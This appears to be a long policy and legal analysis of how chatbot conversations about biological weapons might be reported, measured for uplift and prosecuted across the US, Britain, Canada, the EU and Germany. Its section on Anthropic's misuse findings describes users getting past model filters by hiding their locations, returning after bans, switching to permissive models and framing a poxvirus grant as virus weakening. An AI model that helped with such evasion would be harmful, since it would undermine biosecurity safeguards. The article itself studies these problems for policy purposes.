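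A law on biological threats could have the same design. It would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it required companies to scan every chat or punished them for failing to notice a threat. The proposed Cooper Davis Act, a US bill on reporting online drug sales, comes close to this because it would forbid companies from deliberately blinding themselves to violations. That would close a loophole, but it would also pressure companies to search for violations.

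A clearing house for biological threats might also need a warrant to read anything that the reporting company had not already examined. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one image attached to an email to a known image of child abuse, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The center opened the email and looked at three other attachments. A federal appeals court held that the center counted as part of the government, or at least as its agent, and that it had searched further than AOL had.

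Courts disagree about messages that only software has examined. Lexipol describes a Wisconsin case in which Snapchat's software flagged a video that no employee had watched. The trial court excluded the evidence, but the state supreme court allowed it. A federal appeals court had ruled the other way in 2021 on images flagged by Google's software. PPSA (2026), a privacy group, urged the US Supreme Court in June to treat an officer's viewing of such material as a search, at least when the law forced the company to report it.

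A court may exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful search. Suppose a law requires OpenAI to scan for biological threats, a flagged chat leads officers to a man's house, and they find ricin. A judge who thinks the compelled scan violated the Constitution could exclude both the chat and the ricin from his trial, so a strict duty to scan might help a guilty man escape conviction.

This danger is limited. Courts often admit evidence that officers gathered in good faith, and the Supreme Court applied that exception in *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) to officers who had relied on a law that a court later struck down. Ackerman's conviction also survived because of this exception. Whatever happens at trial, the police would still have taken away the ricin. The constitutional problem therefore affects punishing attackers much more than stopping them.

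All this assumes that the Fourth Amendment protects chats. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose that protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018 in *Carpenter*, a case about mobile-phone location records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. In *Chatrie*, the Court held by six votes to three that the police had also carried out a search when they acquired location data to find a robbery suspect, according to Best Lawyers. The law firm Perkins Coie still calls protection for chatbot conversations an open question, although it reports that a panel of specialists thought existing decisions supported such protection.

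### What companies may disclose in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, generally forbids communications and data-storage companies from giving the contents of users' messages to the government without legal process. An exception allows, but does not oblige, a company to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

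Congress removed the word "immediate" from this exception in 2002, so the danger doesn't have to be imminent. OpenAI's threshold at the time of Tumbler Ridge was stricter than the Act because it required a credible and imminent risk. The company could probably have reported the ricin user who wrote about killing their parents, if it believed the threat. The exception would be much harder to apply to someone who only asked twenty questions about a pathogen.

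The danger from a plot to make a biological weapon may be severe, but if the attack is months away, a company could doubt that the danger calls for disclosure "without delay." Congress could remove that doubt without making disclosure compulsory, by adding an exception for biological threats like the one it added for reports of child sexual abuse material.

Whether the Act covers chatbots is not completely settled. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that it does. For more than 20 years courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer is on the other end, and she sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently. The government seems to agree. An agent who sought a user's ChatGPT records cited the Act in his application, though Pfefferkorn admits he may have reused a template. The FBI also got a warrant for a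 suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok.

If she is wrong, the Act does not stop AI companies from giving chats to the police whenever they like, though their own privacy promises or other laws might. That would make a reporting duty easier to write, but it would leave users with less protection in every case the duty did not cover.

### Limits in Canada and the EU

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. According to the government's Charter Statement on Bill C-34, tabled in the House of Commons on 19 October 2026, a law that authorises a search must balance privacy against the government's aim and intrude no more than is reasonably necessary. The statement is not a legal opinion. *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* (Geist, 2026) reports that most of the statement repeats the one for an earlier bill, and that the new analysis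 deals with the social media ban for children under 16 and the age checks.

Canadian courts are less willing than American ones to let the police rely on a private search. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards found marijuana in a bus-station locker, put it back and called the police, who took it without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards' search was private but that the police had violated section 8, and it excluded the drugs from evidence. In *Spencer* (2014), the Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider is willing to share it. Hannaford also cites *Marakah* (2017), in which the Court found that the sender of a text message could still expect privacy after it reached someone else's phone.

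A Canadian reporting duty would therefore need its own legal authority to let police receive chats without a warrant. Parliament could defend that authority more easily for stated threats to life than for suspicious questions about biology, because the intrusion would be narrower and the reason for it stronger. Canadian privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security.

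Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from giving online services a general duty to monitor what they carry or store. The EU's top court had applied the same principle in *Scarlet Extended* (2011), when it refused to let a Belgian court make an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for illegal music files. Governments can order narrower searches. In 2019, the EU court allowed an order to remove posts identical or equivalent to one a judge had already found defamatory.

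A duty to find biological threats would probably require companies to scan everything, because such threats can take any form and software can't find them just by searching for copies of known posts. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act avoids this by requiring companies to report only threats they already know about. Even if a chatbot falls outside the Act, governments would still have to respect the EU's rights to privacy and free expression.

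### Published thresholds and voluntary standards

Companies currently decide whom to refer "largely in private and at scale", according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*. Geist would first make them publish their referral standards and yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities. The digital safety plans in Bill C-34 would provide much of this information. If the published standards turned out to be too strict, he would then have the government develop uniform ones.

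EFF also wants companies to publish the number of demands they receive from police, warn users before complying and fight bulk orders in court. A complete account would also include the number of conversations companies give police voluntarily, because a company that refused every improper demand could still volunteer thousands.

Published thresholds could also reduce the chilling effect. A novelist who knows that OpenAI reports only stated plans to hurt someone has less reason to avoid asking about poison. But an attacker can also read the threshold and leave out the words that would trigger a report.

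Diab prefers voluntary standards, which governments would negotiate with companies, police and mental-health professionals. In early March 2026, Canada's AI minister got OpenAI to promise to set up a direct line to the RCMP, improve its review of high-risk cases and reconsider old ones. Getting those promises took weeks, while Bill C-34 may take years. But in July the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had not told any authority about the users who had asked about biological weapons. The public accounts don't show whether the company's review included them.

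### Incident reports that name no user

California and New York have passed laws that require incident reports. The EU has a voluntary code that explains how to meet a legal duty, and the AI Incident Reporting Act is a bill before the US Congress. *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), from the business news site PYMNTS, gives the details of that bill.

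| Measure | What companies report | To whom and how fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophic harm that a model helped to cause | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, broadly as in California | The state, within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
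| EU code for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health linked to a model | EU AI Office; 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Voluntary code since July 2025; the European Commission could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous incidents, including evasion of safeguards, access to a model's inner parameters and potential biological threats | Commerce Department, within seven days | Bill introduced in June 2026 |

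California's law applies mainly to harm that has already happened. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of the causes. If a chatbot gives someone usable instructions and nobody gets hurt, the company probably doesn't have to file an incident report. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. OpenAI might therefore have had nothing to report under either law, given the facts the Journal described.

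The federal bill looks more useful here because it covers potential biological threats. Two other members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, included incident reporting in a broader draft bill, also in June 2026. PYMNTS reports that Congress was debating whether federal law should override state AI laws, which could affect California's and New York's rules.

An incident report can protect more people than a report about one user. If a regulator learns that ChatGPT is giving out instructions for ricin, it can press OpenAI to fix the fault for all users and warn other companies to check for the same fault. To do this, the regulator needs the failed answer and perhaps the question, but not the user's name.

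### The attacker who has already asked

Supporters of a reporting duty reply that none of these measures stops a particular attacker. The ricin user already had the instructions. An incident report might have led OpenAI to block the next request, and an annual total might have revealed that the company had referred nobody, but neither would have made the parents safer. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues more broadly that people's safety now depends on the whims of each company, and recommends a reporting duty modelled on US child-protection law.

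Opponents can point out that the emergency exception already lets a company warn the police about that user, but the company may also do nothing, and OpenAI contacted nobody. Lawsuits may put some pressure on companies even without a new law. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more litigation over companies' responsibility to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026). But a lawsuit usually comes after somebody has been hurt, and fear of being sued can encourage over-reporting just as fear of a fine can.

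The privacy arguments are strongest against laws that make companies search for suspects or report people for unusual questions. They are much weaker when an employee has already read a user's plan to kill someone. A duty to report the plan adds no surveillance, and few people would expect the company to keep it secret. Penalties might still push companies to report vaguer cases too. A law could reduce that risk by punishing only those who knowingly fail to report a stated threat, and by requiring companies to publish how many people they report and how many of those reports the police found useful.

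## How much help the models add

The case for blocking depends on how much the models help. In the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with chatbots did no better on the main test than beginners who had only the internet, but in a study of computer tasks, beginners with chatbots did more than three times as well as those without them. Both results came out in February 2026 and concern models that companies have since replaced.

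### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift study gives the same task to two groups of similar people. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and a model. Without the internet-only group, a researcher who saw a novice succeed with a chatbot couldn't tell whether the novice would have done as well with a search engine. The experts' transcripts in the New York Times have no such comparison group.

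Companies often test a model by itself, which is much cheaper than testing how well people do with its help. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a commentary from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But virologists wrote those questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or which part of the answer is wrong.

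In some trials, participants write a plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven AI companies listed, only Anthropic had run such a trial. One talented participant can change the result in groups that small. The graders can also judge only whether a plan looks workable.

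Results from written plans have also changed as the models have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) compares the published trials, including two from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one in which people scored 2.53 times as high as the control group with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.

Computer tasks, such as analysing data or answering hard technical questions, have right answers, so they are easier to score than a plan. Laboratory work is closest to what an attacker would have to do, but it is the slowest to test, and the public laboratory trials before 2026 had ten participants or fewer.

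### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so company filters can't be the reason for a poor result.

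The participants had five tasks. Nobody gave them written procedures or told them which supplies to use. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks that stand in for part of the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant. The result is very imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

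Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the other. Given the results they got, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Other measures suggest there may be a moderate effect. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That gap just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models finished the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated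 that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The result surprised specialists. Before it came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the core tasks:

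| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. This is a reason for some caution when experts read a chatbot's answer and judge that a student could follow it.

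### The computer-task study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

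Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracy with models was about three and a half times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which rules out a small effect. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had the internet but no models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

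Even with a model, the novices got most answers wrong. They often did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that they sometimes overruled good advice or asked poor questions. About 90% of the novices with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so the refusals and filters of 2025 did little to hinder them.

Models gave no advantage in one problem set, a virology design exercise. People without models scored 58% and people with them 53%, too close to count as a difference. The organisers had given everyone the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage. If so, models help novices largely by finding the right public source and explaining it. The evidence for this is thin, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that exercise and some models refused to help with it.

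### How both results can be true

The two studies' results differ because their tasks differed. The age of the models does not explain it, since people in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Questions on a screen test whether someone can find and apply information, which models are very good at. Laboratory work also requires a person to keep samples clean, notice when something looks wrong and repeat delicate procedures for days.

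Suppose that 60% of beginners can find workable instructions on the internet and 90% can with a model, but only one in ten beginners has the skill to carry them out. A test of knowledge would show a big improvement. In the laboratory, the success rates would be 6% and 9%, a difference of about two people in a group of 77. A trial with groups that size would almost certainly miss the difference.

Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks, long enough to find most things with a search engine, so a model that saved them a day of reading might not have changed who finished. A patient attacker would also have weeks or months. On this view, the laboratory trial is the better guide to whether a beginner could succeed, and the computer study to how quickly they could learn what to try.

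*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, interprets the two studies in much the same way, concluding that models may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. That conclusion applies to novices using 2025 models, and it could change if laboratories hand more of the physical work to computer-controlled machines.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

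People who doubt that chatbots add much danger usually point to the need for tacit knowledge, meaning practical laboratory skill. Their best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and had also tried to make biological weapons. According to *Bioweapons*, an online research report, the cult had a budget of $1 billion and scientists with doctorates, yet it could not successfully deploy anthrax or botulinum toxin. It could have bought any textbook it wanted, which suggests that it lacked practical skill rather than published information.

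However, the failure doesn't show exactly what the cult lacked. If its scientists made mistakes that a specialist would have caught, a chatbot that answers like a specialist might have caught them too. Some of what people call tacit knowledge may be knowledge that nobody had bothered to write down.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make that argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND. They think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and give a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They identify what makes such projects succeed and argue that a model can describe those factors in words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory task, and conclude that models can already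 guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

The bomb-maker's case is good evidence that an amateur can learn difficult technical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and can die or change without any visible sign. Brent and McKelvey judged only what the models wrote, and nobody tested the guidance in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had people do laboratory work with newer models, and access to those models did not measurably increase the number who finished.

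Yet the same trial gives some support to those who doubt the importance of tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so it seems people can learn some of the skill from video, if not from text. In another task the models often gave wrong technical answers, so some people failed because they had bad information.

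If beginners fail because they lack manual skill, a more accurate chatbot will help them only a little. If the cause is wrong answers from the chatbot, each new model could help them more, and a result from mid-2025 will go out of date quickly. The trial found signs of both problems but could not measure how much each contributed.

### Newer models and trained users

The models in the laboratory trial were already becoming outdated when the results came out. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in METR's commentary that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, but warns that trials can understate what a model could do for someone who uses it well. For example, 40% of the participants who had access to models never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had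 gone wrong.

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from written work. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether its Mythos Preview model helped people with biological expertise write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's results, gives an average score of 0.27 out of 1 for people without a model and 0.68 for those who used Mythos Preview as an agent. People who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The gain is large, but many mistakes remain. Someone who knows enough to spot them may still be able to use the plan.

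By September, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1, two models later in that class, had reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places the model below CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence independently, pointed out how much the CB-2 judgement depends on evaluations that people have to run by hand, which are slow and which few outsiders can repeat.

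Open-weight models have had less testing. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of written plans that found no statistically significant uplift. The company had not checked the result in a laboratory, where its trials were still at an early stage.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns trained people, since the laboratory trials described here used novices. Several of the specialists who read the New York Times's transcripts worried more about experienced biologists. Someone who already has the laboratory skills lacks only the information, which is where models help most. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but admits that these will be much harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new,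 and the experiments need closer supervision.

### What Anthropic found among its users

A company can also look at what its customers do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

In one case, a filter stopped a request for help with a grant application from a military research institute. The proposed research could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The request came through a reseller that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the reseller's operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

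In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to its weakest ones, which the company estimates gave limited, mostly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, which the filters mostly allowed by design because it can also lead to painkillers.

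In three of the five cases, Claude gave substantial help before Anthropic closed the accounts, so the headline of Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, overstates what the filters did. It may also overstate what the users were doing, since Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. The article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the military case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

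Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the findings before publication, went further and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published evidence does not establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers. It shows that they hid their locations and, in some cases, what they were working on. But a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide his location to use Claude for any work, including vaccine research. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

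Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. Writing a grant application in an hour saves a lot of time, but it falls far short of making a virus. The cases also can't show how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without it.

The users in these cases had training, colleagues and probably laboratories, so the trial with 153 beginners is weak evidence about them. They also had alternatives when Claude refused, which supports the argument that skilled users will switch models and weakens the case for relying on one company's filters.

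### What would change each side's mind

Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the original risk as well as the uplift, because uplift multiplies that risk. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people were 1 in 10,000 without chatbots, and chatbots made success 1.4 times as likely, the pooled estimate from the laboratory, they would add a chance of 1 in 25,000. Blocking would then be worthwhile even if every attacker switched to an open model three months behind, as assumed earlier, because the added chance would exceed the threshold of about 1 in 34,000 for that case. If the original chance were one in a million, the same uplift would add only 1 in 2.5 million, and blocking would not be worthwhile.

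This calculation also assumes that chatbots don't change the number of attempts, but they might increase it. In the laboratory study, people with access to models were more likely to start a task, and in the computer study they were more confident in their answers.

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that 25% of people with models completed the core tasks in such a trial, compared with 5% of people without them. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This covers outbreaks, including those caused by laboratory accidents, that kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. That trial result ought to sway at least those supporters of open answers who oppose blocking because they think chatbots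 add little. But the forecasters expected a lower success rate, with a median prediction that 7% of the group with models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Supporters of blocking would need more evidence to change their minds, partly for statistical reasons. By a standard calculation, a trial with about 50 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%. Having the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 in each group. Another trial of 153 people could therefore detect a large rise but could not rule out a doubling, which might be enough to justify a narrow block. Supporters would reasonably want a much larger trial that found almost no gain among participants who had learned to use the models well, and a similar result for trained biologists.

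Even that would hold only for the models tested. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he says most of the expense is fixed and skilled staff are scarcer than money. He also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters take months to develop.

His proposal works only when a company can act on a trial's results. If a trial showed that Claude or ChatGPT gave attackers a lot of help, Anthropic or OpenAI could tighten the filters that week. Reflection AI could not do the same for copies of Beam that people had already downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model has to run the trial before releasing it.

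## When preparation becomes a crime

A person who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon may have broken no law, however much the answer helps. In the United States, they usually commit no biological-weapons offence until they try to obtain the material. In Britain, reading the answer can be a crime even if they don't plan to hurt anyone. In Germany, reading instructions is a crime only for someone who intends a terrorist attack. If a law required companies to report crimes, whether they had to report a given conversation would therefore depend on the country.

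### Why the law usually waits

Criminal law doesn't punish most thoughts and early preparations. A court can't observe thoughts, and a purchase or search alone rarely shows what the person meant to do next. People also change their minds. A man who buys poison after a quarrel may throw it away the next morning, and he has more reason to do so if the law still treats him as innocent.

Waiting is harder to justify when the harm is very large or the police can't stop it at a late stage, as when a contagious disease has already been released. Legislatures have therefore created preparatory offences, which punish steps taken before an attempt begins. Some of these offences existed long before legislatures worried about lone terrorists. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, pointed out in *Strafbarkeit wegen Vorbereitung einer schweren staatsgefährdenden Gewalttat* (BGH, 2014) that the criminal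 code had many offences of this kind, including one on preparing a war of aggression.

If two people agree to commit a crime, conspiracy law usually covers them, because the agreement is itself an act. A chatbot is not a person and can't be a party to a conspiracy, so that law doesn't cover a user who plans an attack alone with its help. Germany had a similar gap, and one stated aim of the 2009 bill that created section 89a of its criminal code was to reach lone offenders whom the older rules on joint plans could not punish.

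### The tests for attempt

A person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit an offence and go far enough towards it without completing it. Courts have long disagreed about how far that is. Suppose a man who plans to poison his brother reads about toxins, buys one, drives to his brother's house and puts it in the dinner.

Under the last-act test, the man is guilty of attempted murder only once he has done everything he thinks necessary, which here means poisoning the dinner. English judges used versions of this test in the nineteenth century. It gives him the most time to turn back, but the police can't charge him with the attempt until he has poisoned the food.

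Under the dangerous-proximity test, guilt depends on how close the defendant came to succeeding. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a payroll clerk they meant to rob. They never found him, and the state's highest court held that they had not come close enough for attempted robbery. By that reasoning, the poisoner might not be guilty of an attempt until he reached the house, and perhaps not even then if his brother was away.

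A third test requires unequivocal conduct, meaning that his actions must show a criminal purpose by themselves, as if the jury were watching a silent film. Driving to a brother's house does not show one. Under the strict version, his words do not count, so a chat in which he announced the murder would not help prove that he had gone far enough.

Under the Model Penal Code, a template for state laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, whether preparation is a crime depends more on what the person has already done than on what remains to be done. The person must have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate his criminal purpose. The code's examples include lying in wait, scouting the scene, and possessing materials that have no lawful use in the circumstances. Federal courts and many states follow this approach or something close to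 it. The approach suits cases with chat logs, because a purchase that is weak evidence of criminal purpose by itself can be strong evidence once the buyer has described what he wants it for.

England is stricter with prosecutors. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, the defendant must do something "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. In *R v Geddes*, a man entered the toilets of a school in Brighton with a large knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough to convict him of an attempt. In *R v Toothill*, a man who had entered his victim's garden and knocked on the door was guilty of attempted burglary. A person can therefore come very close to committing a serious crime without being guilty of attempting it. The maximum sentence for an attempt is the same as for the completed crime.

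Section 22 of the German criminal code sets a similar limit. An attempt requires an immediate start on the offence, judged by the person's own idea of how he will commit it. Buying the tools does not normally count. Unlike English law, German law also lets him escape punishment for the attempt if he voluntarily gives it up, which leaves him a reason to turn back.

Courts in all three systems can convict someone whose plan could never have worked. A man who buys harmless powder believing it is ricin has still tried to buy ricin, so the police can replace a toxin with something safe before they deliver it.

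Whether an act counts as an attempt also depends on which crime the prosecutor charges. In England and Germany, ordering a toxin is only preparation for murder. But if acquiring the toxin is itself a crime, ordering it is probably an attempt at that crime. Biological-weapons laws make possessing or acquiring a weapon a completed offence, so the ordinary law of attempt applies to a buyer long before anyone is in danger.

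### Offences that reach further back

The main US statute is section 175 of the federal criminal code, which govinfo, the government's publishing service, reproduces in *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, and anyone who attempts, threatens or conspires to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. "For use as a weapon" includes any purpose other than protective or preventive work, genuine research or another peaceful aim. The prosecution doesn't need to show that the defendant had chosen a victim.

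Section 175 also has a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison, for knowingly possessing a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can win a conviction for this offence without proving what the person planned to do with the material. The section doesn't make it a crime to read about a toxin. The offence also excludes material in its natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted, so a gardener doesn't break the law if a poisonous plant grows wild in the garden.

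Britain has a similar law, the Biological Weapons Act 1974, which forbids anyone to develop, produce, acquire or keep a biological agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 also covers some toxins, including ricin. But British terrorism law applies at much earlier stages of preparation.

Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 applies to a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism or to help someone else commit them. If he does anything to prepare, he is guilty and can go to prison for life. The prosecution doesn't have to identify a particular attack. Buying a rucksack could be enough if the jury is sure he bought it to prepare for terrorism.

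Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, whether or not they have any terrorist intention. Since 2019 it has also applied to anyone who views such information online. The government originally proposed to punish only people who had viewed the material three or more times, but under the version Parliament passed, one viewing is enough. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

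The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed section 58 in *R v G* and *R v J* (2009). The information must offer practical help to a terrorist and must, by its nature, call for an explanation. A train timetable doesn't qualify, although a bomber might use one. The defendant must know that he has the information and what kind it is. A person with a reasonable excuse is not guilty. The Act specifically protects journalists and academic researchers, as well as people who had no reason to think that a document contained such information.

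Germany rewrote its own provisions in the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which came into force on 2 April 2026. Section 89a now punishes preparation for a "terrorist offence" with six months to ten years in prison. Murder qualifies only if its purpose is to seriously intimidate the population, coerce an authority, or destroy or badly damage the basic structures of a state or an international organisation. The murder must also be capable of seriously damaging a state or such an organisation.

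Section 89a lists the kinds of preparation that count. They include:

- taking instruction in making or handling weapons or toxic substances
- making, obtaining or keeping such weapons or substances
- doing research to develop biological weapons
- obtaining or keeping items that are essential for making a weapon.

For all of these, the person must intend to commit the terrorist offence himself, or must know or intend that his preparation will help somebody else commit one. Attempting any of the first three is also a crime, but trying and failing to obtain essential items is not.

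The items on instruction and research could apply to conversations with chatbots. If a court decided that a chatbot can "instruct" someone, or that a long series of questions amounts to research, a user with a terrorist plan could face ten years in prison for the conversation alone. If the chatbot refused to answer, he might still be guilty of an attempt. Neither reading is certain, and the wording on instruction may require a human teacher.

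Section 91 of the German code has a lower maximum sentence, three years, and covers reading more directly. It makes it a crime to obtain material that could serve as instructions for a terrorist offence in order to commit one. Trying to obtain the material is not a crime under this section, so a refusal could keep the user from being liable under it.

Someone who wants to poison a relative for money falls outside both sections because he has no terrorist purpose. He would still break Germany's War Weapons Control Act, which doesn't require a terrorist motive, if he made or acquired a biological weapon. The Act's definition of a weapon excludes substances that serve civilian or research purposes.

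### One user in three countries

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to make a toxin and gets a usable answer. He saves the answer, then writes that he intends to kill someone. Later he tries to order the toxin from an online seller, and it arrives.

| Step | United States (federal law) | England and Wales | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks and reads the answer | Usually no offence | Section 58, if he knows what kind of information it is; section 5, if he intends terrorism | Section 91, if he studies it in order to commit a terrorist offence |
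| Saves the answer | Usually no offence | As above | As above |
| Writes that he intends to kill | Usually no new offence, but evidence of purpose | Usually no new offence, but evidence of purpose | Usually no new offence, but evidence of purpose |
| Tries to order the toxin | Attempt under section 175, if he wants it for a purpose that isn't peaceful | Probably an attempted weapons offence, if he means to get the toxin and has no peaceful purpose | Probably attempted acquisition of a biological weapon, if he has no civilian purpose; section 89a too, if he intends terrorism |
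| Receives the toxin | Section 175: life if he wants it as a weapon, up to ten years if he simply can't justify having it | Completed weapons offence, with no need to prove a planned attack | Completed weapons offence; section 89a too, if he intends terrorism |

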